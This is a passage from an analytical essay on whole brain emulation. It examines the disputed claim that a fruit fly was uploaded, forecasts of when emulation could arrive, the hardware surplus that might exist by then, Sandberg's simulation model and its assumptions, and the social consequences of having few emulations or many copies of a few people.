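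In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The video showed a fly walking, grooming and eating. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that much of this did not come from the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's program reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and converts it into commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Software that could already make the body walk and groom then carries out the commands. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into movement, and Eon simulated none of them.

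The essay's most damaging point is that a short list of rules could replace the brain model. If the program made the body groom whenever it met dust and feed whenever it met sugar, the video would look much the same, so the behaviour can't show whether the brain model works.

The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari also found too little in Eon's blog post to support its claims, and Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the methods, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, complained publicly that he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon Systems' technical description, *How the Eon Team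 Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest than the announcement and calls the fly a work in progress. The company still plans to emulate a mouse next, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

In September 2026, the Janelia research campus released a better map, a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The builder of the Beat Saber fly admitted that it had learned a single piece of music and couldn't play others. So flies are now in much the same position as worms, with a complete map and enough computing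 power but no emulation.

It is less clear whether larger brains will be harder to understand. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that they may be easier, because neurons in large networks are more interchangeable and small errors matter less. Another replied that this holds only if the errors are independent. A microgram of LSD in the brain is about ten molecules per synapse, yet it profoundly changes a person's experience because it pushes many neurons in the same direction. Leaving a neuromodulator out of a model could have a similar effect, but random mistakes in tracing the wiring probably wouldn't.

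### Forecasts of arrival

An Allen Institute article from May 2026 estimates that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse model could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

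Those error bars put the human date anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century. They extend only toward later dates, so the late 2040s is an optimistic date, not a central estimate. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as recent progress might suggest. AI can trace neurons and write software, but many other steps involve handling living or preserved tissue, and each depends on the ones before it.

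The two forecasts aren't independent. The Allen Institute article reports on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, a group that includes Schons, Philip Shiu of Eon and an Allen Institute researcher. People outside the group seem more cautious. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists thought even uploading a fly was probably decades away.

### The case for computing power

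Computing power could still arrive last if emulation needs a fine level of detail. Even at the recalculated requirement of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, one real-time emulation at level 5 would need more than twenty data centres the size of New Carlisle.

The next table shows when a project with a billion dollars could buy enough processing power for one emulation. It uses the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, in which processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years. Real prices have matched this trend fairly well so far.

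| Level | FLOP/s needed | Affordable for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2023 |
| 5 | 10<sup>21</sup> | 2042 |
| 6 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2068 |

If Schons's date is right and level 4 is enough, computers will have been ready for about 25 years when emulation arrives. If level 5 is needed, they will have been ready for only a few years, or will be ready at about the same time as everything else if the roadmap's printed requirement of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s is correct. If level 6 is needed, computers will not be ready until two decades after Schons's date. Memory would also be a problem at level 6, since a million terabytes would cost over $16 billion at June 2026 prices for fast memory.

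The hardware may arrive sooner than the table suggests, because the roadmap's total for level 6 is probably too high and special-purpose chips could help. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study of climate modelling in which custom processors cut the cost by a factor of 24 to 34. A similar gain for brain emulation would bring each date forward by about nine years. The hardware could also arrive later, because the table assumes that today's pace of improvement will last another forty years, which is far from certain.

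Most participants at the 2007 workshop expected a level between 4 and 6. In the table, understanding is the most likely to come last at level 4 and probably at level 5, but computing power would be the most likely at level 6.

### Poor understanding makes emulation more expensive

The level of detail an emulation needs depends partly on what researchers know, since builders who lack a short rule for how a synapse changes may have to simulate its chemistry. The extra computation can easily cancel out the benefit of faster computers. At the roadmap's middle rate of improvement, a twenty-year lead in computing power lets a project run about 3,700 emulations for the price of one. If the builders have to work at level 5 instead of level 4, each emulation needs a thousand times as much arithmetic, so the same money pays for fewer than four. At level 6, it doesn't pay for even one.

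Simulating a brain's individual molecules would take far too much computing power. Bartol and colleagues modelled about a thousand molecules in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds took about ten days on one supercomputer node, so simulating a single synapse in real time would take about 86,000 nodes, and a whole brain would take more than 10<sup>19</sup>.

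Poor understanding also makes scanning more expensive. Expansion microscopy can label about four to six kinds of protein at a time, and up to 20 if technicians stain the tissue repeatedly. Researchers who don't know which proteins matter will want to record as many as possible, and each round of staining adds microscope time. If they leave out an important protein, they can't record it later, because scanning destroys the brain.

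It is therefore too simple to give each capability a single date. Every level of detail has its own dates for scanning, understanding and computing power, and emulation becomes possible at that level when the last of them arrives. The first emulation will use whichever level is ready soonest:

**date of first emulation = earliest, over all levels, of (the latest of scanning, understanding and computing power at that level)**

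Suppose that researchers find reliable rules for level 4 in 2060 and that scanning is ready by then. By the table's trend, a billion dollars would buy enough arithmetic for about 600,000 emulations on the first day. Now suppose instead that the level 4 rules will take until 2080, but researchers know enough chemistry for level 6 by 2060. The first emulation would arrive in 2068, when a billion dollars could finally run it, and there would be just one. In both cases people would have spent decades waiting for neuroscience. (The dates are invented, and the calculation ignores memory.)

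But finer detail can't always make up for missing knowledge. For a level 6 model, someone has to measure the concentrations of a hundred chemicals in every compartment and the speeds of their reactions. Even BAAIWorm, which is very detailed, relies on guesses about its synapses. If researchers lack both the data for a detailed model and the rules for a simple one, they have to wait while the hardware surplus grows.

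Researchers might also simulate the chemistry in a few synapses and use the results to find a simpler rule for the rest. At the speed Bartol and colleagues achieved, simulating one hour of a spine's activity would take a thousand nodes about four days, or perhaps a year if a full model of learning needs a hundred times as much work. That is a lot of computing, but researchers wouldn't have to repeat it for each emulation. If a few thousand such runs were enough to find the rule, poor understanding would delay the first emulation without increasing the computing power needed to run each copy.

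## How large could the hardware surplus be on arrival?

While a project waits for scanning or neuroscience, computing power keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the project could afford the hardware for one emulation D years before the other requirements are ready, and that a dollar buys ten times as much computing every T years. When emulation finally works, the number of emulations the same money can run is

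**surplus = 10<sup>D/T</sup>**

If the wait is 20 years, the roadmap's rate for ordinary computers, a tenfold gain every 6.4 years, gives an exponent of 3.1 and a surplus of about 1,300. The supercomputer rate, a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, gives an exponent of 5.4 and a surplus of about 250,000. The surpluses differ by a factor of almost 200, even though the two values of T differ by less than a factor of two.

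### Computing per dollar today

Epoch AI calculates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate performance per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 years, so a 20-year wait would produce a surplus of about 2,900-fold. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a surplus of 470-fold to 25,000-fold. The estimate also covers only three years, and growth was uneven during them. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

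*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, fitting growth rates to the data-centre processors that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. The table lists these rates alongside the others.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Years per tenfold gain | Surplus after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer arithmetic (2008 roadmap) | 86% | 3.7 | 250,000 |
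| Ordinary computer arithmetic (2008 roadmap) | 43% | 6.4 | 1,300 |
| AI chip performance, 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 | 2,900 |
| 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 6.7 | 940 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 31% | 8.5 | 230 |
| Memory capacity on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 9% | 27 | 5.6 |
| Memory bandwidth on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 8% | 31 | 4.5 |

The 32-bit rate includes the special AI circuits from 2020 onwards, so the arithmetic that a brain model can use has improved even more slowly. An older analysis by Epoch AI also found slower progress than the 2023–2025 figures. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs popular in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs. Over 20 years, these rates would give surpluses of 810-fold and 110-fold respectively.

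The memory figures matter most if an emulation can make do with fairly simple neurons, because memory then decides how many chips it needs. In that case a 20-year wait gives a surplus of about five, not thousands. (Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust prices for inflation. An adjustment of 2.5% a year would raise five to about eight.)

Growth was slow partly because of what Nvidia chose to sell. The study divides the price of a whole processor by its memory, but buyers were paying mostly for arithmetic. A company that built machines for emulation could attach more memory to cheaper processors. At the rate Sandberg and Bostrom gave for ordinary memory, a tenfold gain every 4.8 years, the surplus would be 15,000. But fast memory hasn't kept up with that trend. In June 2026 it still cost about 40% of the price their forecast implies for ordinary memory in 2007.

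Hardware prices can also rise for a while. Nvidia launched its RTX PRO 6000 at about $8,565 in March 2025 and now lists it at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an investor who says that rents have risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, which has more memory. A shortage like this would hardly affect a surplus built up over decades, but it could cancel most of one built up over five years.

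The formula gives the computing power that a fixed sum buys. The world's total stock of chips has grown faster than that, because buyers also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. Twenty years of growth at that rate would multiply spending by about 30,000, to far more than the world economy produces. Over long waits, most of the surplus therefore has to come from cheaper computing.

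### Sandberg's model, step by step

The length of the wait is as uncertain as the rate of progress. Sandberg tried to put probabilities on both in his 2014 model, a program that generates 100,000 possible futures at random and records when emulation arrives in each.

In each run, the program first picks the level of detail that an emulation needs. The choice centres on level 5, the consensus of the 2007 workshop, with a spread of about one level either way. The program then uses the roadmap's estimates to find the computing power needed. It also picks the project's computer budget, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.

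The program also forecasts computing power per dollar. It draws a random sample from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The sample is the same size as the original data, but some data points are repeated and others are left out. The program then fits an S-shaped curve to the sample, so that growth is fast at first and later levels off. Different samples give curves with different ceilings. Computing is ready in the year when the budget can buy the required power, which never happens if the curve levels off too low.

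The program picks a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning and neuroscience begins. Scanning then takes a random time, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. (If the result is negative, the program drops the minus sign.) The time for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought it was the hardest part to predict. Emulation arrives when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

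Hardware never became good enough for emulation in 20% of the runs. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with 2.4% of arrivals before 2040, a quarter before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Among the runs where emulation arrived, computing power was the last requirement met in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

### Overshoot

Overshoot uses a budget of a million dollars, whatever the project actually spends:

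**overshoot = computing power that $1 million buys on arrival ÷ computing power one emulation needs**

The overshoot equals the surplus multiplied by $1 million and divided by the budget. For example, a billion-dollar project that waits 20 years at Epoch's rate can run 2,900 emulations, but its overshoot is only 2.9.

When computing power is the last requirement to be met, the budget buys exactly one emulation. The overshoot is then between 0.001, for a project that costs a billion dollars, and 1, for a project that costs a million. A budget in the middle of the range, about $32 million, gives 0.03. Small budgets take longer to become sufficient, so they are more common among the compute-limited runs, and the typical overshoot in those runs is probably somewhat higher than 0.03.

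When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, the overshoot can be enormous. Sandberg reports that at least half of his runs have overshoots below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10<sup>16</sup>.

The half with overshoots below 1,000 is half of all successful runs. Since 56% of those are compute-limited and can't exceed 1, we can learn very little from that figure about the other 44%, which are limited by scanning or understanding. It isn't entirely clear whether the top quarter and top tenth are also shares of all successful runs. The passage begins with the scanning- and understanding-limited runs, so they might be shares of those alone. In that case, about 11% of all successful runs have overshoots in the billions and about 4% reach 10<sup>16</sup>. If they are shares of all successful runs, more than half of the scanning- and understanding-limited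 runs have overshoots in the billions. The wording slightly favours this second reading, which would make huge surpluses the normal result whenever computing is ready first.

Today's rate of progress is too slow to produce an overshoot of three billion or 10<sup>16</sup> by the model's median arrival date, 50 years after Sandberg wrote. At a tenfold gain every 5.8 years, a project with a million dollars would have to wait about 55 years for the smaller overshoot and 92 years for the larger. A project with a billion dollars would have to wait 17 years longer in each case. The largest overshoots come from runs in which computing improves much faster, the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple, and neuroscience still takes a long time. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these runs are.

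### How the hardware curve drives the answer

Sandberg also ran the model with different historical data, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. Computing power did not become sufficient in 51% of these runs. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date was 2059, slightly earlier than before. Neuroscience became the requirement most often met last, in 51% of those remaining runs, followed by computing power at 32% and scanning at 17%.

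Lower hardware ceilings appear to bring emulation forward and make computing power less often the last requirement to arrive, probably because they exclude the runs in which brains are hard to emulate. Those runs never succeed, and the results count only successful runs, so most of the runs left are ones in which brains need little computing power. The two versions look much more alike when the results are given as shares of all runs.

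| Outcome, as a share of all runs | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power never becomes sufficient | 20% | 51% |
| Computing power arrives last | 45% | 16% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 28% | 25% |
| Scanning arrives last | 6% | 8% |

With either set of data, computing power is the obstacle in about two-thirds of the runs, and scanning or neuroscience in about a third. The choice of data mainly affects whether computing power eventually becomes sufficient and, if so, how large the surplus is. With Nordhaus's data, the median for 2100 is about 60 billion times lower, and Sandberg reports less dramatic extremes.

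His third version drops the S-shape and assumes that computing power per dollar grows at a constant rate forever. The median arrival date still moves later, to 2115, because the constant rate follows the average over the whole historical record, including slow early decades, whereas the S-curves reflect the faster progress of recent years. Computing power is generally the last to arrive, and overshoots are mostly mild.

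That constant rate looks too slow. At level 5, a project with $32 million needs about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, about 100 million times the roadmap's figure for 2007. Reaching that level in 2115 implies a tenfold gain only about every 13 years, but ordinary arithmetic per dollar has grown tenfold about every six years since 2007. The 2115 date therefore deserves little weight, though it shows how sensitive the model is to a curve that nobody can check for decades.

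### Physical limits

Sandberg's S-curves spread out enormously by 2100. The middle 90% run from 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 3.0 × 10<sup>46</sup> MIPS per dollar, a range of 37 powers of ten. (One MIPS is a million instructions per second.)

The top of this range, 3.0 × 10<sup>46</sup> MIPS per dollar, is physically implausible. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing one bit per atom could perform up to 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer. Even at the Bremermann limit, a much higher theoretical maximum of about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram, one dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms.

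Energy rules out much more of the range. Most computer operations destroy information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so you can't work out the inputs from an output of 0. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at room temperature. In Sandberg's median curve, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS in 2100. If each instruction erased just one bit, a dollar's worth of hardware would draw over two megawatts, and an hour's electricity would cost about $220 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

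Sandberg knew that his separate forecasts of energy efficiency begin to pass Landauer's limit after 2050. But the model leaves out the cost of energy and picks the energy and hardware curves independently. It can therefore combine extremely cheap processors with any level of power consumption and still count every emulation those processors could run.

Reversible computers could in principle avoid the limit by never erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to convert any computation into a reversible one, as *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) explains, but building such machines is much harder. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI computer, rejects one company's reversible design because its components are too big, and calls the practical hurdles immense. Cooling a computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero would make the minimum heat per bit a hundred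 times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as this saved.

Conventional chips will reach an efficiency limit well before Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that these chips could become only about 200 times more efficient than they were in 2023. They added up the minimum energy for switching transistors, for charging the wires between them and for leakage, and aimed to be right within a factor of ten. Efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) expected efficiency to reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, the average from 1946 to 2009.

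Renting 20,000 H100s today costs $40,000 an hour, and they use $2,800 of electricity in that time. If hardware became 2,900 times cheaper and chips became 200 times more efficient, an emulation that needs this much computing power would cost about $14 an hour for hardware and $14 for electricity. Making the hardware free would then only halve the running cost. With conventional chips and the same program, a given running budget could therefore support at most about 3,000 times as many emulations as today.

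Reaching even that figure also requires progress in memory. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, as much energy as 30 operations on 16-bit numbers. An event-driven emulation that moves 11 petabytes a second would use about 440 kilowatts for memory access alone, which would cost about $44 an hour.

A better program or a specialised chip could waste less energy than a cluster of H100s. The next table therefore assumes that every operation uses as little energy as Ho and colleagues think possible. Their estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule is for four-bit numbers, which are far too coarse for a neuron's voltage, so the counts in the table are high estimates. The computing requirements are the totals printed in the roadmap. The count for level 5 would be 5 instead of 0.5 if it used the recalculated total of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

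| Level | FLOP/s needed | Power per emulation | Emulations that $1 million of electricity runs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.2 watts | 5 million |
| 4 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 210 watts | 5,400 |
| 5 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.1 megawatts | 0.5 |
| 6 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.1 gigawatts | 0.0005 |

Five billion emulations could run for a year on a million dollars of electricity only if each needed no more than about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range.

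### The model's other assumptions

Sandberg says that his inputs are mostly his own guesses and that readers should treat the results with a lot of caution. He had little basis for the 30-year window for the start of research, or for the time that neuroscience would take. So the fact that neuroscience arrives last in 35% of runs is not independent evidence about whether it will be the obstacle.

The model also treats the level of detail and the speed of neuroscience as independent. In reality, a project with enough hardware to run ten million emulations at level 4 might try to run one at level 6 instead of waiting for better rules. If it succeeded, emulation would arrive earlier and with no surplus. A simple brain combined with a very long wait is therefore less likely than in the model.

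Sandberg considered only processing power, because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years earlier. That assumption now looks wrong at level 4, where memory is the tighter limit on current chips. It is more reasonable at level 5, where processing power is still the tighter limit. But during a long wait, memory would come closer to being the limit there too, because processing power per dollar grows several times faster than memory per dollar.

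There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10<sup>27</sup> MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level. The roadmap puts that level at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>20</sup> MIPS if each instruction performs one operation. On his median curve, a project with $32 million could buy more than 10<sup>28</sup> MIPS in 2100, easily enough to meet the 10<sup>20</sup> requirement. A mistake only in the text wouldn't affect the results, but if the program compared FLOP/s with MIPS directly, it made every requirement a million times too high. With that corrected, computing power would be the last to arrive less often, and the overshoots would be even larger.

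Two other simplifications tend to make the surplus smaller. First, budgets in the model never exceed a billion dollars, even a century from now. Larger budgets would make computing power sufficient sooner, which would lengthen the wait for the other requirements. Second, the S-curves assume that the price of computing eventually stops falling, which Sandberg calls pessimistic.

Finally, the model may leave out a requirement. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott 2014) points out that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that the rest may contain bottlenecks. A bottleneck outside computing would delay emulation while computers kept improving, which would increase the surplus.

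### Which surpluses are plausible?

The compute-limited part of Sandberg's results deserves weight because, when computing power arrives last, the overshoot is at most 1 by definition. How often computing power arrives last depends mainly on whether emulation needs a level as fine as 6, and the model's only evidence on this is the workshop's poll.

If computing is ready first, today's prices give a better starting point than the S-curves. Epoch uses a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. A first emulation with all its synapses might need 44,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.1 billion. If human emulation arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic forecast, the same money would run about 7 emulations if the number grows with memory per dollar, at 9% a year, about 400 if it grows with 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, and about 6,500 if it grows at Epoch's 49% a year. The corresponding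 overshoots run from 0.006 to 6.

The lower part of this range is more likely for a simple brain model on the kinds of chips sold now. The upper part would require memory to improve as fast as AI arithmetic, which is possible if enough buyers want it but hasn't happened so far. A delay of another 20 years would raise the lowest figure from 7 to about 37 and the highest to 19 million, but a similar budget wouldn't cover the electricity to run that many.

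A surplus of several to a few thousand emulations is therefore much easier to defend than one of millions. A surplus of billions is extremely unlikely unless someone builds practical reversible computers and also makes memory vastly cheaper. A much simpler brain model wouldn't be enough by itself, because even at level 3 each emulation needs 50 terabytes of memory, which would cost about $830,000 at the June 2026 price of fast memory.

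## What would each order of arrival mean for the first emulations?

If computing power arrives last, the first emulations will be few and expensive, and people will probably see them coming. If neuroscience arrives last, success may come as a surprise, when there is already enough hardware to run many copies. If scanning arrives last, there may be many emulations, but of only a few different people. Sandberg sketched these outcomes in 2014 without examining them in detail. They depend on the order of arrival less strictly than his sketch suggests, because a bigger budget can buy more hardware for the first emulation, and a later discovery can change how much it needs.

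### Warning from animals

If computing is the last requirement to arrive, researchers will already have working brain models and a way to scan brains, and will lack only an affordable computer big enough for a human brain. They will be able to afford one for a smaller brain, so Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because emulated animals would show that the method works before anyone could apply it to a person.

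Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap includes a series of animal emulations, starting with the worm *C. elegans* or another creature with a fixed set of nerve cells, followed by a snail or insect, a mouse or rat, and a larger mammal. Each step would test the method. For example, researchers could train an insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responded as the insect had learned to. Emulating larger mammals would show how well memory, skills and individual character survive the process.

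The roadmap's lead times put a mouse emulation 11 or 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation 3.2 or 5.4 years before. The shorter time in each pair matches the supercomputer trend and the longer one matches the trend for ordinary computers. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every T years, then

**lead time = T × log<sub>10</sub>(human requirement ÷ animal requirement)**

The lead times imply that a human brain needs about 930 times as much computing as a mouse brain and seven times as much as a macaque brain. These ratios give different lead times at more recent rates of progress.

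| What gets cheaper | Years per tenfold gain | Mouse before human | Macaque before human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer arithmetic (2008 roadmap) | 3.7 | 11 years | 3.2 years |
| Ordinary computer arithmetic (2008 roadmap) | 6.4 | 19 years | 5.4 years |
| AI chip performance, 2023–2025 | 5.8 | 17 years | 5 years |
| Memory on Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 27 | 80 years | 23 years |

These lead times assume that animals and humans need the same level of detail. They also assume that a human scan is ready as soon as the computer is, although a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The least realistic assumption is that the budget never changes. If the hardware for a mouse costs $1 million, the hardware for a human costs about $1 billion at the same prices, and a government or a large company could buy it the year the mouse emulation first works rather than wait 80 years for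 cheaper memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected solid demonstrations to attract large investors. So a mouse emulation that gave the public early warning might also attract investment that shortened the warning period. They thought a firm would probably not invest if it didn't expect to own what it developed, but that this might not deter a government.

### Would the change be gradual?

Emulations could remain a scientific curiosity long after the first one. If the first costs about a billion dollars, the price would take another 17 years at the 2023–2025 rate of progress to fall to a million dollars, where emulations would begin to compete with people.

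The larger budget is a thousand times the smaller, which is also roughly the ratio between a human brain and a mouse brain. A billion-dollar project could therefore run its first human emulation in about the same year that a million-dollar project ran its first mouse emulation. A mouse emulation would give many years of warning before a human one only if the projects had similar budgets.

A project could also succeed earlier by running its emulation slowly, which Sandberg mentions but doesn't model. This wouldn't help at level 4, where memory is the limit on current chips, but it could help a lot at level 5. About 125,000 H100s, which would cost $3.3 billion at 2025 prices, have enough memory for a level 5 emulation. If running it in real time takes 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the recalculated requirement, they could run it 120 times slower than that. At the recent rate of progress, the same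 budget wouldn't buy real-time speed for another 12 years.

Such an emulation would prove that the method works, but it couldn't do much else. It would take 20 minutes to produce ten seconds of speech. If its learning rules contained an error that showed up only after a month of experience, its builders would have to wait ten years to see it. Slow emulations would give more warning, but many faults would remain to be found once faster hardware arrived.

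Renting chips could also make the first success happen sooner. The 44,000 H100s needed for a level 4 emulation with all its synapses cost about $1.1 billion to buy, but $88,000 an hour to rent at two dollars per chip. If someone will rent out that many chips in one place, a hundred hours would cost $8.8 million, which is long enough for the emulation to hold conversations and take tests. The public might get less warning, because a small project is easier to overlook than a billion-dollar one.

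The argument for a gradual change also depends on nobody outspending the first project. The world's AI chips could run about 900 emulations that take 44,000 H100s each, so a government that took over data centres could run hundreds of copies without waiting for new chips. At level 5, the same chips could run only two emulations in real time, and each would draw about 21 gigawatts on H100s. The change would have to wait for new factories and power stations, or for much better chips. Sandberg also expects energy to matter most in the early compute-limited cases.

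The number of emulations could grow quickly even if the first one is very expensive, because its builders may discover that they can leave out most of the detail. Suppose the first emulation runs at level 6 on a machine with a million terabytes of memory, and experiments on it show that level 4 is enough. The same machine could then hold 125 emulations, with plenty of processing power to spare. Computing power would have been the last requirement to be met for the first emulation, but a discovery in neuroscience would soon have created a surplus of it.

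### Many copies of a few people

Hanson's *The Age of Em* lists brain scans and models of brain cells among the requirements for emulation. Researchers have to develop the models only once, but they need a new scan for every person. If scanning is the last requirement to be met and the most expensive, copying an existing emulation will be much cheaper than emulating someone new.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a one-year scan with 16,000 microscopes would require $1 billion to $2 billion in microscope components and about as many workers as one large factory. Finishing in a month would take twelve times as many microscopes.

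The microscopes could be reused, so the second scan would cost far less than the first, but it would take the same facility another year. If computers could run 900 emulations when the first scan was finished, all 900 might be copies of the same person. Present scanning methods also destroy the brain, which would limit the choice of volunteers.

Each copy would wake up remembering the original's life, and Hanson points out that someone would have to convince it that it was an emulation. The copies would start with the same skills, opinions and loyalties, and any damage or error in the scan would affect all of them.

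In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls a group of related copies a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. For instance, an employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour. Most people would presumably object to being deleted, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

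The same method could keep copies loyal. Their managers could test one copy exhaustively, make many more from the same saved state, and replace each before its experiences changed its values. A government could staff its army and police with these copies. Shulman sees a danger of permanent totalitarianism, but also a way to enforce treaties. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams of copies that each state had tested, and reset them regularly so that they couldn't pass on military secrets.

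All this depends on finding people whose copies would agree to be deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. This is weak evidence because the survey didn't cover copies that exist side by side, as Shulman notes, and because agreeing with a theory of identity is much easier than accepting one's own deletion. But a project that scans only a few people can search for the rare person whose copies would agree, so the choice of the first few originals could matter a great deal.

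Originals could also be scarce in the other cases. If computing is last, there are few emulations of any kind, and the first project may well run only one person. The scanning-limited case differs in how many copies each original could have.

### A breakthrough after years of little progress

If neuroscience arrives last, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after so long without visible progress that most people no longer think the field worth watching. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also links the amount of warning to the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling arrive, according to the notes of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book.

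A participant in that discussion suggests that emulation might arrive more abruptly than most technologies because it would copy a design that evolution has already finished, whereas engineers usually improve their own designs step by step. The participant compares this to picking the lock on an advanced civilisation's store of nanotechnology. Early improvements in lock-picking would yield no nanotechnology, and then one more would yield a great deal.

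The comparison is good, but it probably exaggerates the surprise. Brain models can be partly right, as when the fruit fly model predicted which neurons respond to tastes. Researchers would also probably emulate a mouse before a human, even if their computers were big enough for both. The mouse emulation might be the real surprise, and even on Schons's optimistic forecast, governments would then have several years to prepare for a human one.

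But warning wouldn't remove the hardware surplus, so people could have years of warning and still face a large first generation of emulations. Sandberg's sketch treats warning and scarcity as if they came together, as they do when computing is the limit and an animal emulation succeeds while human emulations are still expensive. If neuroscience is the limit, the hardware for many human emulations could already be running other software when the mouse emulation succeeds. The remaining delay would be the time needed to scan a person and adapt the models from mouse cells to human ones.

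### Are earlier transitions gentler?

The idea that a long wait makes the change more abrupt comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a common prediction that human-level AI will arrive before 2060. This prediction assumes that computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within several decades, and that researchers will probably write human-level AI software within two decades of that. "Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

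Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) describes the argument that he and Shulman presented in response. He finds the premise about hardware fairly plausible, but notes that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. He then considers what follows if software is or isn't the obstacle:

1. More hardware makes a working AI more effective, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
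2. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They can add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware.
3. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough. Once somebody finds the right software, there is room for many copies immediately.
4. Therefore an early transition should be gradual and a late one abrupt.

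Sandberg expected software to be an obstacle because important ideas are rare and experiments take time. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. He also observed that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, without an equally dramatic improvement in AI. That observation describes AI in 2010, but the argument about spare hardware doesn't depend on it.

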